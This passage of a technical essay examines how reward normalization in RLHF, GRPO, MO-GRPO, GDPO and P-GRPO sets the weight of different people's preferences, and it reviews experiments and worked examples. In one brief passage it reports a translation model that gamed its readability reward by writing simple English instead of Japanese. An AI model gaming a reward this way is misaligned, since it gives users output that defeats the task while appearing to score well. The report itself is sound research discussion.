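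They solve this by adding a small penalty on (r(y) + r(y′))² for each compared pair. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* also uses this penalty. It pushes the two rewards towards opposite values, such as −1 and 1, without restricting the gap between them. This sets the offset by convention, so that each compared pair has an average reward of about zero. The sampling policy's responses may be better than the compared ones for some prompts and worse for others, so their average reward can still vary between prompts.

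People could also supply the missing information. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of individual responses don't have this freedom, although ratings reintroduce differences in how harsh or lenient raters are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines whether comparing responses to different prompts would help. Annotators would then have to judge, for instance, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre explanation of a tax form.

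None of this is necessary for calculating weights. A language model's policy affects how it answers a prompt but not which prompt it gets. If Ana's rewards for one prompt are all 10 points higher, every policy's expected reward rises by the same amount. Developers can therefore divide rewards by the square root of the average variance within prompts and ignore the variance between prompts. This is the broad normalization that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, with each prompt treated as a decision.

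Centering each prompt's rewards before calculating the standard deviation has the same effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) says earlier work normalized rewards to average 0 for every prompt, though the stated purpose of doing so was to reduce variance in training.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares how far apart different reward models score good and bad responses. To put the models on a common scale, it divides each gap by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the evaluation set. Two models with identical gaps for every prompt could then get different results, because this standard deviation also depends on offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

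### What the prompt averages contain in practice

Comparisons don't determine the offsets, but a trained network's offsets are not random. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study reward models used to select training data, where developers keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. They tested six reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% of responses. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt.

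Subtracting the averages left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained only on comparisons, so even these models' averages partly reflected which prompts had better responses.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained some reward models to match each prompt's average rating and others to match only the differences in rating between responses to the same prompt. At the larger of the two sizes they trained, the model trained on the averages ranked responses to the same prompt correctly 75.3% of the time, and the model trained without them did so 76.1% of the time. But the model trained on the averages selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher.

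These results favor keeping the averages when selecting data, but not when calculating people's weights. A high average may mean that the responses to a prompt are good or that the prompt is easy, but not that the person cares more about which response the model gives. Developers who use summed rewards to select data across prompts could calculate each person's weight from the variance within prompts and apply it to rewards that still include the averages.

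The ratings also indicate how much the choice might matter. Differences between prompts make up 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings and almost none in the later HelpSteer2's. If two people's rewards had these shares, including the differences between prompts would lower the first person's weight by about 14% relative to the second's. This effect is far smaller than in the invented example, but training a reward model only on comparisons does not keep its offsets close to those in the ratings.

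### Which subjects the prompts cover

Using only the variance within prompts solves the problem of offsets, but the weights still depend on which prompts are in the set. Suppose some prompts are about religion and the rest about travel. Each has two equally likely responses, and Ana and Ben always disagree about which is better. Ana's rewards differ by 12 on religion and by 2 on travel. Ben's differ by 2 on both, so his standard deviation is 1 and his normalized rewards differ by 2, whatever the mix of prompts.

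| Share of prompts about religion | Ana's standard deviation | Ana's normalized preference on religion | Ana's normalized preference on travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 | 10.3 | 1.72 |
| 10% | 2.12 | 5.66 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 4.30 | 2.79 | 0.46 |

Ana wins on religion and loses on travel in all three cases. But as the share of prompts about religion rises from 1% to 50%, her preferences about travel lose almost three-quarters of their weight, even though her opinions about travel and the model's responses stay the same. A third person with mild preferences about travel could then outweigh her much more easily.

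This may be reasonable if the aim is to give people equal influence. When half of all conversations are about religion, Ana gets her way in half of all conversations, so it seems fair for her to have less say over the rest. But this argument holds only if the prompts reflect how people really use the model, and training sets often don't. Developers may include many prompts about self-harm or weapons because the model needs more training on them. The people who care most about how the model handles those subjects would then lose influence over everything else.

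Developers can avoid this by calculating the weights on a sample of ordinary use, even if they train the model on a different set of prompts. They would have to protect that sample from manipulation. If the sample came from users' own prompts, Ben could reduce Ana's influence over travel by asking the model many questions about religion.

Calculating separate weights for each subject would make the mix of subjects irrelevant, but like other narrow methods, it would ignore that Ana cares six times as much about religion as about travel.

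## GRPO: normalizing over a few responses to one prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) normalizes rewards separately for each prompt, over a few responses the model has just generated. DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe it as the main method for training on problems whose answers a program can check.

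GRPO training often uses a single reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If developers instead use a separate reward for each person and normalize each reward separately, GRPO sets the interpersonal weights anew for every prompt.

### How GRPO scores a response

For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and the reward function scores them. Training then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

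advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives 0/0, which counts as 0.

Suppose the model answers a prompt with A twice, B once and C once. Ana's rewards are 2, 2, 0 and −8, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 4.12. The advantages are 0.73 for each A, 0.24 for B and −1.70 for C. This is variance normalization with these four responses as the reference set, each with probability 1/4.

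### Adding rewards before or after dividing

To train on Ana's and Ben's rewards together, developers can add them and normalize the total, or normalize each person's rewards and then add. The same four responses give different results:

| Response | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Advantage if we add first | Advantage if we normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice) | 2 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.09 |
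| B | 0 | 3 | 0.74 | 1.88 |
| C | −8 | 1 | −1.72 | −1.70 |

If we add the rewards first, the model learns to give both A and B more often. If we normalize first, it learns to give A slightly less often, because Ana's dislike of C, which is in the group, shrinks her normalized preference for A over B to a fifth of Ben's preference for B. If the group had been A, A, B, B, the two preferences would have canceled exactly.

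Adding people's rewards before normalizing keeps the weights implied by their raw rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation still changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer F to G by 5 points on one prompt, but disagree on another, where the totals differ by only 1. If half the responses in each group are of each kind, the advantages are 1 and −1 on both prompts, so a near tie affects training as much as a strong unanimous preference. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, warn that when rewards conflict, their total can vary so little that the division amplifies noise. Normalizing each person's rewards before adding them avoids this by giving F an advantage of 2, because both people prefer it, and the disputed responses 0.

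In the TRL training library, the setting for normalizing first is called "normalize_then_sum". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this approach essential when rewards have very different scales or variances.

A common argument for normalizing first is that adding first discards information. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) proves that if we add first, a response's advantage depends only on its total, given the other responses in the group. A response worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben then gets the same advantage as one worth 0.5 to each. That may be a defect when the rewards measure different qualities of a text, but when they belong to different people, adding them means ignoring how the total is divided. Normalizing first also adds the rewards, but with different weights.

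Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, make the argument with three responses. One reward gives them 1, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0 and 1, so each response's total is 1. Normalizing each reward before adding them still produces advantages of zero, because the two sets of normalized rewards are exact opposites, although *GDPO* states that the advantages would be nonzero. The same happens whenever two rewards add up to the same total for every response in a group. When the totals are equal, the order of adding and normalizing can matter only if there are at least three rewards.

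### A majority vote in groups of two

The size of the group also affects the objective that GRPO optimizes. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives this objective for a single reward. In a group of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. GRPO therefore trains the model to produce responses that are likely to beat those of its previous version in a pairwise comparison.

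If we normalize each person's rewards separately over groups of two responses and then add them, the result is a majority vote, as with any two-item menu. The resulting preferences can therefore form the cycle that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use to argue against narrow methods.

With very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that the objective becomes

(expected reward under the new policy − expected reward under the previous policy) / (standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy)

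The previous policy is the version of the model that generated the responses. If we normalize each person's rewards separately, each person's weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of their rewards over the previous policy's responses to the prompt.

Arrow's three-person example shows how much the group's size can matter. Two people give x, y and z rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the third gives them 0.5, 1 and 0. Suppose the model produces x and y equally often and z some of the time, and we normalize each person's rewards within each group and then add the results. The table shows when x has a higher average advantage than y.

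| Group size | x does better than y if z makes up less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% of responses |
| 3 | 64% |
| 8 | 17% |
| Very large | 0.9% |

A group without z favors x by two votes to one, while a group with z usually favors y. Small groups often don't include z, even when it is fairly common, so they often favor x.

Adding people's normalized rewards can give the majority its preferred response almost every time. Vojnovic and Yun consider a prompt with only two possible responses and a penalty strength of 0.04, which was TRL's default when they wrote. They show that the trained model gives the better response at least 96% of the time with groups of two, and at least 99.8% with very large groups, however small the difference in reward. If three people's normalized rewards are added and they split 2–1, the sum in each group equals the normalized reward of one person in the majority, so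 the third person would get their preferred response at most 4% of the time.

Groups of two can also favor majorities for a different reason. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a model to match the spread of people's answers to survey questions. The reward was higher for popular answers and included a penalty when two responses in a group matched. In a group of two, both responses get the same penalty, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only the reward for popularity. The model collapsed onto the most common answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Leaving out the division would not have helped, because the subtraction caused the problem.

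### Weights that change during training

Everyone in Arrow's example likes z least, so training makes it rarer. If groups are very large and x and y are equally common, the model first moves toward y. Once z falls below 0.9% of responses, the model starts to move back toward x. Training has the same effect as Arrow's removal of z, but gradually. Nobody's rewards have changed, but the developers could get either x or y depending on when they stop training.

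In practice, x and y would not stay equally common, which would shift the turning point. But once z has disappeared, x always has the higher average advantage, so the model moves toward x as long as it still sometimes produces it. Weights fixed at the start, when all three responses are equally common, would favor y throughout.

The balance between rewards and the penalty for moving away from the original model changes too. Vojnovic and Yun point out that as the model settles on one response, the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks, so the penalty restrains the model less.

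Not all changes in the model affect the weights on people's preferences. If the model only ever answers a prompt with A or B, Ana's standard deviation is always two-thirds of Ben's, whatever the mix, so their preferences cancel in every group. The weights drift when the model also gives a third response that people rate differently.

### Yes-or-no rewards in a group of eight

Many rewards used with GRPO are simply 1 or 0. Suppose a response either satisfies a person or doesn't, and the model produces eight responses. If k of them satisfy the person, the standard deviation is √(k(8 − k))/8, and the normalized scores are as follows:

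| Responses that satisfy the person | Score for satisfying | Score for not satisfying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each person's rewards are normalized separately, the gap between the normalized rewards for success and failure is that person's weight, since the raw gap is always 1. People whom the model rarely or nearly always satisfies gain weight. Suppose that, out of eight responses, one satisfies only Ana, four satisfy only Ben, and three satisfy neither. The first five have equal raw totals, but when the normalized rewards are added, Ana's response has an advantage of 1.65 and each of Ben's has 0.62.

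A large gap doesn't mean a large effect on the model, so this is a weaker safeguard for people with unusual tastes than it appears. Bay and Yearick prove that the total update from a prompt is the standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that favors the successes and the average direction that favors the failures. If that difference is equally large for Ana and Ben, a group with one success moves the model 0.33 units for Ana, and a group with four moves it 0.50 units for Ben. Without division by the standard deviation, the update depends on the square of the standard deviation, and the model moves 0.11 units for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. The division therefore raises Ana's influence from 44% of Ben's to 66%.

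People whom few responses satisfy also have no influence in many groups. If 5% of responses satisfy Ana, there is a 66% chance that none in a group of eight will. Averaged over all groups, and again assuming equally large differences in direction, she has about a quarter as much influence as someone whom half the responses satisfy. Without dividing by the standard deviation, she would have about a fifth as much. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses this imbalance by normalizing over each preference group's past rewards.

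Bay and Yearick measured how common such groups are with one reward, using 215,608 math problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had each attempted 64 times. At those success rates, 44% of problems would give a group of eight with all answers right or all wrong. In a simulated training run, this share rose toward 100% as success rates improved. If each reward came from a person, that person would lose influence as the model learned to satisfy them. Ana's weight would be zero as long as all eight responses satisfied her, so the model could drift toward what Ben wants. If one response then failed her, it would get a score of −2.65 from her.

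This normalization also increases the influence of people who are nearly indifferent between the responses. If a person's rewards are 0.501 for one response and 0.500 for the rest, the normalized scores are again 2.65 and −0.38. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect in agents that got a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Dividing by the standard deviation canceled the factor meant to keep this reward small, and the resulting advantages reached 5 to 9. They could get this large because the software normalized over as many as 200 steps at once, and the highest possible score grows roughly with the square root of the group's size.

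Developers often add a small constant to the standard deviation, as Chen and colleagues do to stabilize rewards that hardly vary within a group. With a constant of 0.01, the score of 2.65 would fall to 0.08. But the constant is fixed, so its effect depends on the scale of each person's rewards. If the same person's rewards were all a thousand times larger, the constant would barely change the score.

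### MO-GRPO's tests

The main experiments on normalizing each reward separately use rewards for qualities such as accuracy, readability and length. Applying their results to people is an inference. Developers can decide how much readability matters and check whether the final text is good, but they have no comparable test for whether one person has had too much influence over another.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) normalize each reward within the group and then add the results. They prove that in very large groups, K mutually uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K with the final advantage. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, so each reward's correlation with the advantage is instead proportional to its standard deviation.

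The rewards' equal correlations with the advantage depend on the rewards being uncorrelated with each other. Suppose two of three people have identical preferences and the third's are unrelated to theirs. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the first two people's rewards each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third person's have 0.45. That seems right if the first two are separate people, but if their rewards come from two reward models trained on the same person's comparisons, that person counts twice.

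Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English to Japanese. They trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with the untrained models' translations. The readability reward varied more, so it dominated ordinary GRPO. These are the results for the Llama model:

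| | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO, adding first | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Same, without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the model trained with ordinary GRPO raised its readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of the Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese after ordinary GRPO, compared with 6% after MO-GRPO.

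Part of the problem was a poorly designed reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for writing in the wrong language, the share of ordinary GRPO's outputs that were not in Chinese fell to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then rated ordinary GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. The judge's ratings are also hard to interpret. It chose the Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO 88.8% of the time on Japanese, even though that model's accuracy and readability scores had barely changed.

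In another test, which is closer to a dispute between people, one reward tended to favor long answers and the other favored answers about as long as a reference text. Ordinary GRPO raised the Qwen model's score on the first reward from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter. If the rewards represented two people with opposed preferences, this outcome would mostly preserve the model's behavior from before training.

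With groups of 2, 4 and 6 responses, MO-GRPO's readability scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.76 and its accuracy between 0.68 and 0.69. This is reassuring for two rewards of this kind, but it doesn't test the case where a majority with slight preferences opposes a minority with strong ones, which requires at least three rewards.

### GDPO's tests

GDPO, which researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026, uses the same separate normalization and adds a step. After summing the normalized rewards, it subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation, both computed over the whole training batch. This stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and without it some training runs failed. The step shifts and scales every response's total by the same amounts, so it doesn't change how much one reward counts relative to another. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes correcting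 for correlated rewards at this stage, also by rescaling the whole batch by a single factor.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO on three kinds of task:

| Task | Models | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | Correctness, format |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 and 7 billion), Qwen3 (4 billion) | Correctness, staying under 4,000 tokens |
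| Programming | DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) | Tests passed, length, and in some runs absence of bugs |

On tool calling, GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. These figures are averages over five runs. The larger model gained less.

In mathematics, GDPO's biggest improvement over ordinary GRPO was for the smallest model on problems from AIME, an American competition. The model solved 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before training, it solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. So GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused by shortening responses. In programming with two rewards, code from models trained with GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

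Ye and colleagues, at Apple, also found that GDPO's normalization worked better than ordinary GRPO for image captions scored on correctness, coverage and language. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2% on questions about images.

Giving two rewards equal weight also doesn't ensure that they improve at the same rate. In the mathematics runs, both methods brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined. When Liu, Dong and colleagues then reduced the weight on length to three-quarters or half, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit about as often as before. Only a cut to a quarter made a clear difference. If Ben's wishes are much easier to learn than Ana's, a model trained with equal weights may satisfy him long before it satisfies her.

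Their solution was to grant the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised the same model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, though responses exceeded the length limit more often. The equivalent for people would be to count Ben's preferences only among responses that satisfy Ana, which would give her priority rather than giving them equal influence.

### The case for leaving out the division

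Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO shouldn't divide by the standard deviation. They object that dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because nearly all the answers in a group are then right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the standard deviation small. They note that researchers commonly normalize over a whole batch, which treats all the questions in it alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same criticism about groups whose answers split 7 to 1, arguing that prompts with evenly split answers contain more information.

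Dr. GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by response length, which had reduced the penalty for long wrong answers. On math problems, a model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than one trained with GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes, and removing the length division could itself shorten wrong answers, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

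Whether the extra weight on hard questions does harm depends on the goal. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulated problems had separate probabilities of success, so the run could not show whether progress on some problems would help or hurt others.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation causes a more serious problem when the rewards come from several people. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO without this division optimizes expected reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does. If developers then add people's rewards together, each person's weight again depends on the arbitrary unit of their rewards.

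An experiment on GDPO's tool-calling task shows the danger of leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues added a correctness reward, which ran from −3 to 3, to a format reward, which ran from 0 to 1, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the division. The model reached an accuracy of 29.3%, close to the 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, but never produced the correct format.

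Unequal ranges cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO gives the two rewards the same relative weights within a prompt and still reached 76% on format. If all four responses in a group score −3 for correctness and only one has the right format, that response has an advantage of 0.75 without division by the standard deviation. If instead one response scores 3 for correctness, the others score −3, and the format is the same throughout, the best response has an advantage of 4.5. With the division, both advantages would be 1.73. Ordinary GRPO may therefore have learned the format from groups in which little else varied.

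Developers could divide each reward by a number fixed before training and then only subtract the group's mean, instead of leaving rewards unscaled or dividing within every group. Ichihara and colleagues tried something close to this. They calculated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and used those values throughout training. The model no longer sacrificed accuracy for readability, and its results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. The researchers conclude that each reward needs a reasonable scale but doesn't have to be normalized within each group.

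For people, fixed numbers would also prevent a majority vote in small groups and stop the weights from drifting as z disappears, but choosing the data is difficult. Ichihara and colleagues found that reward statistics differed between subject areas in translation data from other years, and that this made learning unstable.

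## Personalized GRPO: normalizing over a preference group's past rewards

Ichihara and colleagues took their fixed scales from old translation data, which did not always match the texts used in training. Developers can instead let the scales build up during training, from the rewards the model's own responses receive. Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), which researchers at Apple published in March 2026, does this separately for each preference group, a set of users who are supposed to want similar things. (GRPO's own "group" is the handful of responses to one prompt, called the sample here to avoid confusion.)

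P-GRPO scores a response as follows:

advantage = (its reward − mean of the preference group's past rewards) / (standard deviation of the preference group's past rewards)

The software keeps a running count, mean and sum of squared deviations for each preference group, so it doesn't have to store old rewards. Until a group has enough rewards for a reliable estimate, the software uses statistics from the current batch. The reference set is therefore nearly everything the model has written for that group since training began, and every past response counts equally.

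### A rescaled advantage plus a correction

Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, either in the sample or in the preference group's history. Then

P-GRPO advantage = (σ of sample / σ of history) × GRPO advantage + (μ of sample − μ of history) / σ of history

Suppose a preference group's past rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model now writes four responses with a mean reward of 0.8.

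| Reward | GRPO advantage | After rescaling | Correction | P-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 (twice) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −1.41 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Even the worst response in the sample gets a positive advantage, because its reward is above the preference group's past average. The Apple researchers describe the correction as a signal of the group's progress.

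On average, though, the correction teaches the model nothing. It comes from subtracting one constant instead of another, and training cannot make every response more likely at once, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Write π(y) for the probability of response y, c for the constant, and ∇ for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The average effect of the constant is

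sum over y of π(y) × c × ∇ log π(y) = c × ∇ (sum over y of π(y)) = c × ∇ 1 = 0

Xu and Ding (2025) explain in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that this holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the response. P-GRPO's baseline depends on it very slightly, because the software adds the current rewards to the history before calculating the advantages, but this dependence weakens as the history grows. GRPO's sample mean also includes the reward of the response being scored, which only shrinks all the updates by the same fraction.

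The lasting difference is the division. P-GRPO's average update for a prompt is

(direction that raises the expected reward) / (σ of history)

whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the current sample. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets GRPO's division as an adaptive step size. P-GRPO replaces a separate step size for every prompt with one for each preference group. In the terms used for moral theories, GRPO is a narrow method and P-GRPO is a broad one. If Ana cares more about religion than about travel, her rewards will have more effect on prompts about religion.

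This argument holds only if the baseline is the same for all responses to a prompt. Personalized GRPO meets this condition because a user's preference group is fixed before the model responds. *Stratified GRPO* (2025) has a similar decomposition for AI agents that search for information, but it groups responses by how many searches they contain. The offset therefore differs between responses to the same prompt and affects what the model learns.

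The correction can still affect an individual training run. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice among options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With a low baseline, some runs settled on the option worth 0.7, because the model kept reinforcing whatever it happened to try. With a higher baseline, every run found the best option. Their main results concern a different update rule from GRPO's, but P-GRPO's baseline is low in the same sense whenever a group's rewards have risen.

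Response length can also matter, because the constant no longer cancels if training divides each response's update by the response's length, a step that Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO. A positive correction then favors shorter responses and a negative one favors longer responses, regardless of what the users want.

GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model, which is called clipping. Clipping could distort the weights, but the Apple researchers found that it almost never took effect in their runs.

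### Which groups gain influence

The Apple researchers argue that GRPO suppresses minority preferences and that P-GRPO corrects this. In their example, three preference groups are satisfied by 90%, 10% and 50% of responses. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage is 0.6 for the first two groups and 1.0 for the third, so the third dominates training.

But P-GRPO gives the same numbers if a group's success rate is the same on every prompt and throughout training, because the group's past rewards then have the same mean and standard deviation as a large sample. The two methods differ only when success rates vary between prompts or over time, or when a small sample is unrepresentative.

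The following invented groups show what happens when success rates vary between prompts. The assumptions are the same as in the earlier comparison based on Bay and Yearick's formula: large samples and equally large differences between the directions that favor success and failure.

| How often responses satisfy the group | Influence per prompt under GRPO | Influence per prompt under P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
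| 50% on every prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% on every prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% on half the prompts, 90% on the rest | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The last group loses 40% of its influence because the differences between its easy and hard prompts increase the spread of its past rewards. Such differences increase the spread for any group, so P-GRPO usually divides by a larger number than GRPO does. Groups whose average reward is about the same on every prompt gain influence relative to others, and these could be minorities or majorities.

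The Apple researchers say that P-GRPO helps minority groups by amplifying their updates when the standard deviation of their past rewards is much smaller than that of the current sample's rewards. This can happen when a sample is unusually varied. But because a group's history consists of its own samples, this cannot be typical of the group unless its rewards have recently become more spread out.

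In P-GRPO's algorithm, all the responses in a sample are for the same prompt and preference group. Ordinary GRPO would therefore compare each response only with others written for the same group, so it would not mix different users' rewards.

Neither formula depends on the number of people in a group, either. If 90% of the prompts come from one group, that group supplies 90% of the updates under both methods. *FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for medical diagnosis that does adjust for group size. After GRPO's normalization, it divides each advantage by factors that include the square root of the number of cases in the patient's demographic group and the group's average reward. A group with a ninth as many cases as another and the same average reward then gets three times the weight per case, which raises its total influence from a ninth of the other's to a third.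 The rewards are 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The method would be less suitable for learned rewards, because adding a constant to a group's rewards would change that group's weight.

### The experiments

The Apple researchers tested P-GRPO on four datasets, using Gemma-2B and the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Data | Task | Preference groups |
|---|---|---|
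| MovieLens-1M | Pick the film a user watched next | Ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation |
| KGRec-Music | Describe the song a user played next | Ten clusters based on listening history |
| Goodreads | Write a book review with a given star rating | The five star ratings |
| Synthetic music reviews | Write a review | Seven invented personas |

For example, one persona is a 65-year-old urban planner who likes jazz and dislikes electronic dance music.

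On MovieLens, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right film from four options 65.77% of the time after training with P-GRPO and 63.79% of the time after training with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell as the number of options increased, up to eleven, but remained higher with P-GRPO.

The writing tasks rewarded similarity to a reference text, measured by ROUGE, a family of scores for overlapping words and phrases. These are the results for single words:

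| | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, P-GRPO | Gemma-2B, GRPO | Gemma-2B, P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reviews | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Goodreads | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| KGRec-Music | 0.434 | 0.465 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

The gains are mostly small, and P-GRPO did slightly worse in three of the six comparisons on a ROUGE score based on longer sequences. Two language models acting as judges preferred P-GRPO's text to GRPO's in 67% to 75% of comparisons on Goodreads, depending on the judge and its instructions, but only 50% to 56% on KGRec-Music. Training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

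The researchers also varied the grouping on MovieLens. These runs reached higher accuracy with both methods than the main comparison did.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between the best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, one group for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten groups | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, ten groups assigned at random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
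| P-GRPO, twenty groups | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| P-GRPO, fifty groups | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

Replacing GRPO with normalization over ten preference groups gains 3.8 points. Putting everyone in one group gains 1.1 of those points, so that part of the improvement doesn't come from personalization. This fits with the results in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which divides by one standard deviation for the whole current batch. When models were trained on only 30 competition problems, GRPO reached 95% on those problems but solved none of the next year's in a single attempt, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 2.5% on the next year's.

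The grouping seems to matter for accuracy, which fell at every step, from 75.7% to 72.0%, as the researchers replaced more of the ten groups' labels with random ones. Unequal weights are unlikely to be the main reason, because if the clusters' success rates ran from 65% to 78%, the largest weight would be only about 15% above the smallest. The baselines may have helped by making individual updates less noisy.

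The evidence about fairness is weak. Ten random groups should all have about the same mean and standard deviation, so they should work much like a single group, as the researchers say. Yet the gap between clusters was 18.4 points with random groups and 10.1 with one group. Since these nearly equivalent methods differed by about 8 points, we can conclude very little from the 1.2-point difference between GRPO and P-GRPO with ten groups.

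### When each user gets a separate answer

In all these tests, each output is for one user or preference group, and only that group's reward counts. Ana can get a jazz review and Ben a metal review without either compromising. If the model knows whom it is writing for and can learn every group's preferences, each group gets its favorite output under any positive weights. The weights affect only how quickly the model learns, which groups it favors when it cannot learn everything, and how much the penalty for moving away from the original model limits its adaptation to each group.

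None of the experiments tests a compromise between users. Such a test would require scoring the same response with several groups' rewards, normalizing each reward by that group's history, and adding the results. The next step would be to check which groups' preferences the model followed when the groups disagreed.

The rewards were also on a common scale from the start, because a correct film or a matching word counts the same for everyone. Normalizing by past rewards matters more when the original scales differ, as they do between video games. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one agent on 57 Atari games and normalized using a running mean and standard deviation for each game. Trained on the games' original scores, the agent reached a median of 107% of human performance with this normalization and 0.3% without it. But this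 too tested learning many separate tasks, since getting better at one game does not require getting worse at another.

### Who shares a history

P-GRPO equalizes reward scales between preference groups but not within them. Suppose Ana's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, Ben's have a standard deviation of 3, and both have the same mean. If they are in separate groups, their normalized rewards have equal spread. If they form one group, its standard deviation is 2.24, and dividing by it leaves Ben's rewards with three times the spread of Ana's.

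If their average rewards also differ by 10, the group's standard deviation rises to 5.48. Both then lose more than half their influence relative to people in other groups, even though a difference in averages doesn't measure how much either cares which response the model gives. People in a badly matched group therefore have less influence than people in a uniform one.

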